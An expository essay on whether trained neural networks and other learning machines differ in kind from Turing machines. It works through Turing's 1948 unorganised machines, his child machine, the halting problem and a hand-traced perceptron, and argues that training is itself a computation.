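# Do Learning Machines Differ in Kind from Turing Machines?

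## What is being claimed about learning machines

A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unbounded tape according to a fixed, finite table of rules. Alan Turing described it in 1936 to study what rule-following alone can compute, and it remains the standard mathematical model of a computer program. A learning machine is a device whose responses change with experience according to some rule of change. Today's chatbots are produced by learning. A procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers over many examples, most of them written by people, instead of engineers writing the chatbot's answers. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a system is still a Turing machine or belongs to a different kind of computing device. Those who think it is a different kind point to how its behaviour came about. Those who disagree reply that training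 is itself a computation, so a trained system is another program.

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, hold that learning differs fundamentally from computation, though it involves processes describable as computations. They think that conversing like a human being depends on a mass of local knowledge that people pick up by growing into a culture and that nobody can put in by design. They conclude that "learning/adaption and computation should be clearly distinguished" and that a purely designed machine will never pass the Turing test, in which a tester converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a person.

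Dusko Pavlovic (2026), in *AI: from dead end to living beginning*, distinguishes machines that programmers program from machines that learn from teachers. He takes the distinction from a 1948 memorandum in which Turing contrasted "organised" machines with "unorganised" ones, networks of simple units with largely random wiring that training would later organise. A programmer aims to determine what an organised machine will do, but Pavlovic says we can never completely determine what an unorganised machine will do when it organises itself through learning.

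These views are not quite the same. Pavlovic calls programming and teaching two paths to computation, so for him a taught machine still computes. Edmonds and Gershenson put learning outside computation, at least in their sense of the word, which they tie to a Turing machine that halts. How much the views differ depends on what a Turing machine is and can do.

### A small Turing machine

Turing called his machines "automatic machines". Alonzo Church named them "Turing machines" in a 1937 review (De Mol 2018, *Turing Machines*). At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many internal states, and its head is on one square of the tape. The state and the symbol on that square together determine which rule applies. The rule specifies what to write there, which way to move, and which state to enter next. The machine then repeats the process using the same table of rules.

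In *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, González Fernández (2025) works through an example of a machine that adds. A row of strokes stands for a number, so 3 is 1 1 1, and # marks a blank square. The machine needs two states, q0 and q1, and four rules.

| State | On reading 1 | On reading + | On reading # |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | leave it, move right, stay in q0 | write 1, move right, stay in q0 | leave it, move left, go to q1 |
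| q1 | write #, halt | no rule needed | no rule needed |

To add 3 and 2, one writes both numbers on the tape with a plus sign between them and sets the head on the leftmost stroke.

| Step | What the machine does | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | stands on the leftmost stroke in q0 | # 1 1 1 + 1 1 # |
| 1 to 3 | passes over three strokes | # 1 1 1 + 1 1 # |
| 4 | turns the plus sign into a stroke | # 1 1 1 1 1 1 # |
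| 5 and 6 | passes over two more strokes | # 1 1 1 1 1 1 # |
| 7 | meets the blank, steps back, enters q1 | # 1 1 1 1 1 1 # |
| 8 | erases the stroke under the head and halts | # 1 1 1 1 1 # # |

Changing the plus sign to a stroke joins the two numbers into a single row that is one stroke too long, and the last rule removes the extra stroke. The same four rules add 300 and 200 in 503 steps. The table stays the same size however large the numbers are, provided the tape is long enough. Following the rules also takes no understanding of addition. González Fernández emphasizes this point, saying that a person could follow an algorithm while half asleep.

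### Computable functions, universal machines and halting

A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output on every input and then halts. Addition is one example. As Edmonds and Gershenson point out, the definition requires that such a machine exist, not that anyone be able to find it. Turing argued that the computable functions are all the functions that any mechanical, step-by-step procedure can calculate, a claim philosophers call Turing's thesis. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, explains that if the thesis holds, a proof that no Turing machine computes some function shows that nothing else can compute it either. The claim that learning machines can compute such functions is therefore a strong one.

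The adding machine does one job, but one can write its table of rules on a tape as a row of short strings, one for each rule (state, symbol read, symbol written, move, next state). A universal machine is a Turing machine that carries out any other Turing machine's rules when they are written on its tape. One stretch of the tape holds those rules, another holds the imitated machine's data, and a note records that machine's state and head position. The universal machine finds the rule that fits, changes the data, updates the note, and repeats. Its own table stays the same whichever machine it imitates. Pavlovic states this as an equation. For every machine *f* there is a program *F* such that the universal machine, running *F* on an input *x*, gives *f(x)*.

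De Mol's *Notes to Turing Machines* (2025) traces the universal machine, and the theory behind the stored-program computer, to this step of writing a program in a form that a machine can read as data. A real computer has finite memory, as *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions, so it cannot carry out every computation that a universal machine could.

Not every program stops. If the adding machine's rule for a blank were "move left, stay in q0" instead of "move left, go to q1", the head would step back onto the last stroke, move right to the blank, and repeat these two moves forever. In this example, the loop is easy to see from the table. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program stops on a given input, and no single program determines this correctly in every case.

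Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof. Suppose a program D could take any program and any input, always finish, and correctly report whether that program halts on that input. Then one could write another program, *q*, that uses D as a subroutine. Given a program *p*, *q* first runs D to find out whether *p* halts when its input is *p*'s own text. If D reports that it does, *q* loops forever. Otherwise, *q* halts at once.

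If *q* halts when run on its own text, then D, being correct, must have answered yes, which makes *q* loop. If *q* does not halt, D must have answered no, which makes *q* halt. Both cases are contradictory, so D cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu find that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this argument, though most textbooks credit the result to it. The argument about halting appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Turing's machines were meant to run for ever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no machine can decide in general whether a given machine will keep printing digits for ever. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints one digit for each pair it finds. The program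 is simple, but nobody knows whether it prints for ever, because nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs.

The theorem shows only that no single program can correctly answer, for every program and input, whether the program halts. For any one program and input, the answer is either yes or no, and a trivial program that just prints that word gets it right. Edmonds and Gershenson base their formal argument on cases between these two, using finite batches of halting questions that grow without limit.

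### Weights, learning rules, training and use

Most learning machines now in use are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the network responds. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave quite differently, just as one computer behaves differently when it runs different programs.

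A learning rule is the fixed procedure that computes a network's next weights from its current weights and a new example. The rule usually compares the network's output with the example's target output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats this step over a great many examples. The network is in use when people give it new inputs to get its responses.

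The two can overlap. In some systems the learning rule keeps running during use, so each exchange may alter the next. In others, engineers stop the learning rule before release, which produces a frozen model, a trained system whose weights don't change during use.

Engineers choose the layout of the network and write the learning rule, but they do not write the weights. They usually also choose the examples, or at least where to collect them.

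### A mathematical model and a social relation

People who think that learning machines differ in kind from Turing machines often say that a system that developed through training among people is not a Turing machine programmed by a user. This conflates being a Turing machine with being programmed by a user, two ideas that have little to do with each other.

"Turing machine" is a mathematical term. It covers anything with a finite table of rules of the right form and a tape to work on, however the table was produced. For example, the adding machine's table, with two states and three symbols, has six places to fill. Each can hold any of 18 instructions, since there are three symbols to write, two directions to move in, and three things to do next (enter q0, enter q1 or halt). That makes 34,012,224 possible tables. At least 648 of them contain the four rules for adding, because two of the places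 are never used and the direction of the last move doesn't matter. Somebody who filled in tables by throwing dice would therefore produce an adding machine, on average, at least once in 52,488 tries. That machine would have no programmer, but it would still be a Turing machine.

"Programmed by a user" describes a relation between a person and a tool. The person has a purpose, decides what the device should do to serve it, and gives the device instructions. Some writers hold that AI stands in this relation to us. Margaryan, in *AI is not an agent AI is a tool*, quotes the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev on the machine as "a great tool in our hands". Accepting or rejecting that description of a chatbot doesn't settle anything about rule tables.

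The two ideas came together because for decades nearly every important program was one that somebody had written for a purpose. But we can keep the mathematical idea and let the other vary. The 2003 paper *What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?* does this by defining a learning machine as a programmable machine whose programming procedure satisfies our intuitive notion of learning. On that definition, a learning machine is the same sort of machine as before, but it gets its program differently.

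### Four claims

Once the phrase is taken apart, the statement that learning machines differ in kind from Turing machines can mean at least four things.

The claim that learning machines differ in kind from Turing machines can be about power, meaning that a learning machine can do something no Turing machine can. Edmonds and Gershenson assert this and offer a proof that something can be learned that cannot be computed. Whether the claim is true depends on definitions and theorems, not on who trained the machine or whether the examples came from people.

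The claim about identity over time starts from the word "fixed" in the definition. A Turing machine keeps one table from its first step to its last, while a learning machine may follow different rules in June than in May. Edmonds and Gershenson describe learning as a change in a computational process that is not defined beforehand, and say that a Turing machine therefore cannot implement it. On this claim, what we call one learning system is either a succession of machines or a single thing that no fixed table describes. Assessing the claim requires deciding whether the weights count as part of the machine's rules or as symbols on its tape.

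The claim about authorship is that nobody wrote a learning machine's behaviour. *LLMersion* (2026), a paper on language teaching, says that specialists had to author every capability when rules were written by hand, and then "Machine learning replaced authorship with training." *Discussion on Mechanical Learning and Learning Machine* (2016) makes the more guarded claim that an ordinary computing device owes its ability to human intelligence, whereas learning software gets its ability "at least partially, from learning". Pavlovic's distinction between programmers and teachers falls mostly under this heading.

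The last claim, about community, is that a system that learns among people gets something from them that no single designer could have supplied. Edmonds and Gershenson base this on what they call the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that the human brain gave our ancestors an advantage chiefly by letting them live in groups and build up shared knowledge. If that is right, belonging to a culture is a central part of human intelligence. *Formal Raising* (2026) gives a related account, in which intelligence is the outcome of a structured developmental process. Showing that nobody wrote a system's behaviour is not enough to support the claim about community, because a program that learns a board game solely by playing against itself makes moves that nobody wrote and has had no teachers.

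Edmonds and Gershenson describe a case in which some of the claims hold and others don't. A system spends years among people and absorbs what they know. One could then "compile" the result into a large and complicated Turing machine. Nobody would have designed that machine in any meaningful sense, so the authorship claim holds. The community claim also holds, since the machine's knowledge came from the people around the original system. But the compiled machine has stopped learning and its table is fixed, so the claim about identity over time does not apply. The claim about power fails because the machine is a Turing machine by construction. A frozen model is in much the same position.

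They compare the compiled machine to a person who keeps all memories from before a certain date but can't form new ones. Such a person seems normal at first, but the loss begins to show as the conversation goes on and returns to earlier topics. For the same reason, they expect a compiled machine to pass a short Turing test and fail a long one.

Conversely, a machine can change as it learns even though its teacher planned every change. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes Turing's remark about a machine whose teacher arranges its experiences so that they automatically build it into a form intended from the start. Turing called this procedure "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

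## Turing's designs for machines that are taught

Turing designed several machines that a teacher could shape without planning each change in advance. The earliest designs are in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in the summer of 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he was chief architect of a planned computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). According to Pavlovic, the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, said the report read like a schoolboy's essay. It first appeared in print in 1968.

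Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, argue that Turing was probably the first person to consider building computers out of simple neuron-like units connected largely at random. The researchers who built neural networks in the 1950s seem not to have heard of this work. Turing's randomly connected computers are the unorganised machines of Pavlovic's distinction, and he thought that "appropriate interference, mimicking education" could organise them for a definite purpose. Proudfoot reports in *Child machines* that Turing also suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine, which training organises into a universal machine or something like one.

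### Networks of two-input units

The simplest design, the A-type, consists of units that have two inputs each and are always in state 0 or state 1. They are NAND units (short for "not and"). A unit goes to 0 if both its inputs were 1 a moment earlier, and to 1 otherwise. A central clock makes all the units change together. To wire the network, one draws two numbers at random for each unit *r*, called *i(r)* and *j(r)*, and connects its inputs to the units with those numbers. The same number may come up twice. If *s(r, m)* is the state of unit *r* at moment *m*, the whole behaviour of the network follows from one equation:

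*s(r, m)* = 1 − *s(i(r), m − 1)* × *s(j(r), m − 1)*

In one network of three units, unit 1 gets both its inputs from unit 3, unit 2 gets both from unit 1, and unit 3 gets one from each of the other two. A unit that receives the same signal twice reverses it. If unit 1 starts at 1 and the other two start at 0, then a moment later unit 1 is at 1 because unit 3 was at 0, unit 2 is at 0 because unit 1 was at 1, and unit 3 is at 1 because its inputs were not both 1. The middle column of the table continues this sequence, and the right-hand column shows the result of moving a single wire so that unit 3 gets both its inputs from unit 2.

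| Moment | Original wiring | After moving one wire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The two networks have identical states up to moment 3. Then the original stays at 0, 1, 1 permanently, while the rewired network returns to its starting configuration at moment 6 and repeats the same six configurations forever. The starting states also matter. If all three units start at 0 in the original network, it alternates between 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 forever.

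An A-type with the right wiring can perform any operation on 0s and 1s, because NAND units can be combined to perform any such operation. Copeland and Proudfoot add a practical condition that Turing did not mention. Each unit delays its signal by one moment, so the user has to hold the inputs steady until signals have travelled the slowest path through the network before reading the output.

The B-type adds a way to change the network from outside. Every connection carries a switch made of three more NAND units. Two of them store a constant signal that the trainer sets, and the third combines it with whatever arrives along the connection. If the stored signal is 1, the switch reverses what arrives. If it is 0, the switch always outputs 1, which in effect cuts the connection.

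The three-unit network shows why this has the same effect as rewiring. If unit 3 receives a constant 1 in place of the signal from unit 1, it reverses the signal from unit 2, as it did after the wire moved. Changing one setting therefore turns the network that settles into the network that cycles. A full B-type is more complicated, because the switches on all the other connections also reverse and delay their signals. Because the switches are themselves NAND units, every B-type is also an A-type. Training leaves its wiring unchanged and alters only the signals it stores.

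Turing claimed that a B-type with enough units and the right settings could become a universal machine with a given storage capacity, and so do any required job. He gave no proof, saying it lay too far outside his main argument. Copeland and Proudfoot found that the claim is false of B-types as he defined them. They invite the reader to try designing one that computes "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

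The switches explain why the attempt fails. A NAND unit that receives two reversed signals gives 1 if either of the original signals was 1. With one connection cut, it passes on the other original signal unchanged, and with both cut it always gives 0. Raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output from 1 to 0 in any of these cases, and the same is true of a network of such units. The network therefore can't compute "exclusive or", whose output must fall from 1 to 0 when one input is already 1 and the other changes from 0 to 1.

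Copeland and Proudfoot's remedy is to put two switches in a row on every connection. Two reversals cancel out, so a connection can carry a signal unchanged, and the modified B-type can compute whatever an A-type can. They also point to later universality proofs for other kinds of network. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that a network of at most 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine with a finite tape.

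Turing's designs don't support the claim that learning machines can compute more than Turing machines. McCulloch and Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of two-state units with an external tape compute exactly the numbers that Turing machines compute, and that without the tape they compute only some of them. Copeland and Proudfoot find McCulloch and Pitts's networks equivalent to Turing's apart from timing. Turing does not refer to McCulloch and Pitts in *Intelligent Machinery*. *Toward Turing's A-type Unorganised Machines in an Unconventional Substrate* (2012), a paper on building such networks from small lipid-coated vesicles, calls this surprising given the resemblance. Turing went further than McCulloch and Pitts on training, since they had said little about learning except that a network with unchanging connections could mimic it.

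But Turing had no procedure for finding the right settings of a B-type, so the trainer had to work them out. Copeland and Proudfoot think he needed weights for such a procedure, and they see no sign that he considered them. A learning rule can change a weight slightly and let the network approach the wanted behaviour gradually, whereas a B-type switch can only flip from one setting to the other.

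### Pleasure and pain

The P-type is a Turing machine, not a network, but it has no tape and much of its table of rules is missing. A teacher uses two input lines, one for pleasure and one for pain, to get the table completed. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified example with five states.

| State | Control symbol | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uncertain | A |
| 2 | 0, definite | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
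| 4 | uncertain | A |
| 5 | 1, definite | B |

In each state the machine performs the action in the last column and then uses the control symbol to find its next state. It doubles the number of its present state, adds one if the symbol is 1 but not if it is 0, and divides the result by five. The remainder is the number of the next state. If the symbol is uncertain, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random and records its choice as tentative.

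Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It does B and moves to state 4, where it does A and finds no symbol. If it picks 0, it moves to state 3, because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. There it does B and returns to state 2, because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which leaves remainder 2. It then repeats B, A, B until the teacher intervenes.

A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry definite, which would make this pattern permanent. A pain signal makes every tentative entry uncertain again. If the teacher applies pain when the machine is back in state 2, the machine does B, reaches state 4 again, and has an even chance of picking 1 this time. If it picks 1, twice four plus one is nine, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the machine stays in state 4 and keeps doing A. If A is what the teacher wanted, a pleasure signal at this point makes the change permanent, because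 pain cancels only tentative entries.

*Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013) identifies the P-type with what is now called reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. The two are alike, but the P-type is much cruder, because each signal from the teacher acts on all the tentative entries at once, whether or not they caused the behaviour being rewarded or punished.

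Turing got a P-type to learn how to be a universal machine. He thought this was probably possible with the bare P-type but not easy, and he managed it only after adding an external memory, with actions for moving along a tape and changing its symbols. The abstract of *Intelligent Machinery* describes educating the machine until its organisation was similar to that of an ACE. Turing had no computer to do this on, so he used what he called a paper machine, a person with paper, pencil and rubber who strictly follows a set of rules.

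According to Proudfoot, Turing's method included letting the machine run under continuous pain, which under these rules repeatedly erases whatever the machine has just tried. Turing wrote that the machine learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. The trainer also needed considerable intelligence. Turing called the result "perhaps a little disappointing", because the method was not enough like teaching a child. He also admitted that a P-type with a systematic memory was a good deal more organised at the outset than an A-type.

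### The child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, returned to teaching because he wanted a faster way than hand-programming to produce a machine that could pass the Turing test, which he had just proposed. He guessed that such a machine would need about a thousand million binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. (Sixty thousand digits a day for fifty years comes to about 1.1 thousand million, with no days off.)

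Turing observed that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. So he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He added that mechanism and writing were almost the same from his point of view, so in this comparison education fills the blank sheets with more mechanism.

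The first child program was unlikely to be right, so the experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learnt, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

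Some of the teaching could use reward and punishment. Turing wanted a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He noted that defining the signals this way does not assume that the machine has feelings. He reported teaching one such child machine "a few things", but considered the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify this machine as the P-type.

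However, reward and punishment convey little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives at most one bit from each signal. Turing's example is a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text and receiving a blow for every wrong guess. Identifying one letter of the alphabet takes between four and five yes-or-no answers on average, so a thousand-letter text needs well over four thousand, unless the pupil already knows enough of the language to guess what comes next.

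Turing concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels for giving orders in some symbolic language. Once rewards and punishments had taught the machine to obey these orders, most of the teaching would be done in the language. In one version, the child machine has a built-in system of logical inference and a store of statements marked as established facts, conjectures, theorems, statements by an authority, and so on. If the teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. Its store already includes the statement that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the command to do its homework, and it is built to carry out any command that becomes an established fact. Other commands could regulate its reasoning, such as a command not to use a slow method when a faster one is known.

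In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, Muggleton finds three strategies in the 1950 paper: programming everything, learning from blank sheets, and learning on top of built-in logic and background knowledge. He argues that Turing saw the limits of the first two and recommended the third. This goes a little beyond the text, because Turing presented built-in logic as one of two options, alongside keeping the child machine as simple as possible. Turing did say that some channel besides reward and punishment is necessary. Muggleton's own research combines logic with learning, so this option naturally stands out for him. He is right, though, that Turing was willing to mix programming and teaching in one machine.

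### From paper to robots

People began to build child machines almost at once. Proudfoot describes a program that Anthony Oettinger ran in 1951 on the EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge. The program simulated a small child sent out shopping. It searched a set of imaginary shops, recorded what each had in stock, and could later go directly to the right shop for an item. Donald Michie had discussed the child machine with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. In the 1960s he built a machine that improved at noughts and crosses with training, and his laboratory in Edinburgh built robots that learned to assemble a toy from blocks.

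Turing had also considered giving the machine a body. In 1948 he imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting the result roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. He turned instead to machines that would play chess or break codes and would need hardly any body.

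Rodney Brooks revived Turing's idea of a child machine in the 1990s with Cog, a robot with a head, torso, arms and hands, cameras and microphones, and a "brain" housed separately. Many people helped to train it, for instance to reach for objects and play with toys. Proudfoot sees the child machine mainly in developmental robotics, where researchers want a robot to acquire social abilities in the same order and manner as infants. Javier Movellan's robot toddler, Diego-san, learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth. It made vigorous movements when the object was far away and its "mother" was present, and more precise ones when the object was near. Movellan calls this "the very beginning of gesturing". The result is modest compared with Turing's hope that the machine would understand and speak English.

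### Did Turing see two paths?

Pavlovic considers the distinction between organised and unorganised machines the crux of Turing's idea of machine learning. In his earlier *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024), he makes the stronger claim that Turing assumed machine intelligence would evolve spontaneously.

There is good evidence that the difference mattered to Turing. In a passage that *Passed the Turing Test* quotes, he granted that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any given range of tests, but objected that it would keep making the same sort of mistake and that nobody could correct it by argument. He said a machine that learned from experience would impress him much more. In 1950 he also contrasted teaching, where the teacher may know little about what happens inside the pupil, with ordinary computing, where one tries to follow every step.

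Pavlovic's argument from this is less secure. He matches organised machines roughly with Turing machines, and unorganised machines with networks of two-state units. The P-type doesn't fit, because it is unorganised but is also a Turing machine with gaps in its table. Once teaching has filled the gaps, it has a complete table like any other Turing machine. In the A-type and B-type, too, "unorganised" describes how the wiring came about. If an engineer deliberately wired three units in the way set out above, the machine would behave identically to one wired that way at random.

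In Turing's design, someone writes the child machine's initial program, judges each version, and changes it to correct a particular fault, rather than leaving the machine to evolve spontaneously.

Pavlovic also distinguishes the two paths by predictability, and considers the taught machine the unpredictable one. But his argument comes from the halting problem, which concerns programs in general, including those written by hand. Turing, for example, had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Every step of the three-unit network is predictable, even though its wiring is random.

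Turing's choice of hardware is the strongest evidence against reading him as proposing two kinds of device. He allowed only digital computers in his 1950 test, and he defended the restriction by pointing out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states. An A-type with *N* units is such a machine, with 2 to the power *N* possible states, so a digital computer can run it as a program. Turing described the whole task of getting a machine through the test, including teaching it, as mainly a problem of programming.

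Pavlovic is still right that there are two ways to arrive at a program, and this supports the claim about authorship. But it gives no reason to think that the two ways produce different kinds of machine. Turing wanted to train his networks and P-types into universal machines, which suggests that he expected both ways to produce the same kind.

Turing also planned to have the computer do the teaching. In his 1948 report, as Copeland and Proudfoot relate, he proposed simulating unorganised machines on an electronic computer once one was available, and programming definite "teaching policies" into the same computer. The experimenter would let the system run by itself for a while, then break in like an inspector of schools to see what progress it had made. By the time Turing had a powerful enough computer, at Manchester, his interests had moved to biological growth. In 1954, the year Turing died,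 Farley and Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network at MIT, with the procedure for adjusting its weights written into the program.

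## Why training can be described as running a program

Engineers still train neural networks as Farley and Clark did, by running a program that changes the weights. The main argument against the claim about power is that if one program trains the network and another runs it, the trained network can't do anything that programs can't.

To make this exact, let *w(t)* be the weights after *t* steps of training, and let *x(t)* be the next training example together with its target output. The learning rule is a function *L* that gives the next weights:

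*w(t + 1)* = *L(w(t), x(t))*

When people use the network, another function *f* takes the weights and a new input *x* and gives the output *y*:

*y* = *f(w, x)*

Suppose that *L* and *f* are computable and that every number has a limited number of digits. Then the weights are a finite string of symbols, and a Turing machine can keep them on its tape. Its table needs rules for calculating *L* and *f*. During training, it reads each example in turn, calculates new weights and writes them over the old ones. In use, it reads an input, calculates *f* and writes the output. Learning changes the tape but not the table. Whatever the machine does is a computable function of the starting weights, the examples and the input.

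Both assumptions hold for neural networks that run on digital computers. Engineers write *L* and *f* as computer programs, so both are computable. Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that a language model in use has fixed weights and fixed finite precision. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, sketch a Turing machine that simulates such a model. It keeps the most recent tokens (words or pieces of words) in a buffer and calculates the next token from them. Then it adds the new token, deletes the oldest one, clears its working space, and repeats.

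Weights with infinitely many digits would not fit on a tape in this way. The argument doesn't automatically cover brains either, since Turing thought the nervous system works with continuous quantities, as *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* recounts.

Training usually also involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the examples often come in random order. On a computer, these choices normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. The seed is then one more input, and the same seed and examples produce the same weights. In practice, parallel processors can change the result by adding numbers in a different order and rounding differently, but one could write the order of the additions on the tape too. A truly random source has no seed, but somebody could record its output and supply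 the recording as data.

Edmonds and Gershenson accept that a program can carry out the steps of learning. The learner in their proof is a computational process, such as a Turing machine, together with data that the process modifies as information comes in. This is *L* acting on *w*. They deny only that the whole continuing process is a computation, because it never halts, but that standard would also exclude the machines Turing described in 1936.

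### A perceptron learns OR

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is small enough to follow by hand. It is a single unit with two inputs, *x1* and *x2*, each 0 or 1. It has a weight for each input and a third number, the bias, which it adds to the sum whatever the inputs are. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, explains that the bias does the job of a firing threshold. Here the unit outputs 1 if

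*bias* + *w1* × *x1* + *w2* × *x2* > 0

and 0 otherwise. The learning rule subtracts the output from the target, which gives 1, 0 or −1. It adds this error to the bias and to the weight of every input that was 1. (The step size, which multiplies the error, is 1 in this example.)

The task is to learn OR, which is 1 unless both inputs are 0. The bias and both weights start at 0, and the four cases repeat in the order 00, 01, 10, 11.

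| Case | Sum | Output | Target | Bias, *w1*, *w2* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **(1, 0, 1)** |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **(0, 0, 1)** |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **(1, 1, 1)** |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **(0, 1, 1)** |

The four updates are in bold. At the first one, the unit should have output 1 for 01 but output 0, so the rule adds 1 to the bias and to *w2*. The bias alone now makes the unit wrongly output 1 for 00, so the rule subtracts that 1 from the bias when it reaches 00. The same two updates then happen with *w1* in place of *w2*. After the fourth update, the sums for 01, 10, 11 and 00 are 1, 1, 2 and 0. All four outputs are correct, so the weights and bias stop changing.

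A Turing machine can carry out the same run. Its tape starts with the bias and the two weights, followed by the four cases, each written as two inputs and a target:

0 0 0 ; 0 0 0 ; 0 1 1 ; 1 0 1 ; 1 1 1

The machine marks the case it is working on and reads its three symbols. There are only eight combinations, so its internal state can record which one it read. It then goes to the left end of the tape and reads the squares that hold the bias and the weights whose inputs are 1. In this run these numbers all stay at 0 or 1, so their sum is above 0 exactly when at least one of those squares contains a 1. If the output should have been 1 and was 0, the machine writes 1 in each of those squares. If it should have been 0 and was 1, the case must be 00, and the machine writes 0 in the square for the bias. It then moves to the next case, returning to the first after the last, and halts after a full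 pass without an update.

A finite table of rules is enough for all this, and the table doesn't change during training. The first three squares change from 0 0 0 to 1 0 1, then 0 0 1, 1 1 1 and 0 1 1, as the machine's answers get better. Larger or negative numbers would need more squares each. A language model has billions of weights and a far more elaborate learning rule, but the division between table and tape is the same.

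### Fixing the weights gives another program

Once training has stopped, one can treat the weights as part of the program instead of as data. Stephen Kleene's s-m-n theorem justifies this. For any program with several inputs, and any fixed values for some of them, there is another program that takes only the remaining inputs and gives the same output as the original would with those values. In the name, *m* is the number of fixed inputs and *n* is the number left open. For the perceptron, *m* is 3 (the bias and two weights) and *n* is 2. In the earlier notation, for any weights *w* there is a program *F* such that *F(x)* = *f(w, x)* for every input *x*.

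In the proof, the new program is the old one preceded by instructions that write the chosen values on the tape. For example, "write 0, 1, 1, then apply the unit's formula to the two inputs" is a program for OR. The *s* in the theorem's name stands for a computable function that turns the old program and the chosen values into the text of the new program. A single Turing machine could therefore train a network, attach the final weights to *f*, and print the result as a program.

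This makes precise Edmonds and Gershenson's remark that one could "compile" what a system has learned into a Turing machine. The same construction applies to a language model's inputs. When a company puts fixed instructions before the user's text, it fixes part of *x* as well as *w*, which produces another program.

### The same weights with a different history

The perceptron can also reach 0, 1, 1 with fewer corrections. If the cases come in the order 11, 10, 01, 00, the rule sets all three numbers to 1 at the first case, sets the bias back to 0 at the last, and makes no more changes. A person who notices that OR is true when the inputs add up to more than 0 can skip the training and type in 0, 1, 1 by hand. The three perceptrons have had four corrections, two and none, but they all calculate the same *f* from the same weights, so they can't be told apart by testing their outputs.

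The same argument works for a network of any size. If somebody trains one device and copies its final weights into another that calculates the same *f*, the two will respond alike. To continue learning alike, the second device also needs the same *L*, any other numbers that *L* keeps between steps, and the same examples from then on. The two are the same kind of computing device despite their different histories.

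Typing in the 540 billion parameters of the model used in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) would take about 17,000 years at one per second. Copying a file of the parameters has the same effect, and companies do it all the time. A computer that runs a chatbot need not have taken any part in its training.

Someone who accepts that training can be described as running a program may still want to classify devices by origin. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the same paper and ink as a real one, but the law treats it differently because of where it came from. Biologists classify animals by descent. Edmonds and Gershenson also classify by origin when they contrast designing a Turing machine with learning one. In a remark about bacteria, they suggest that it may be more accurate to attribute the intelligence to evolution than to the resulting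 organism.

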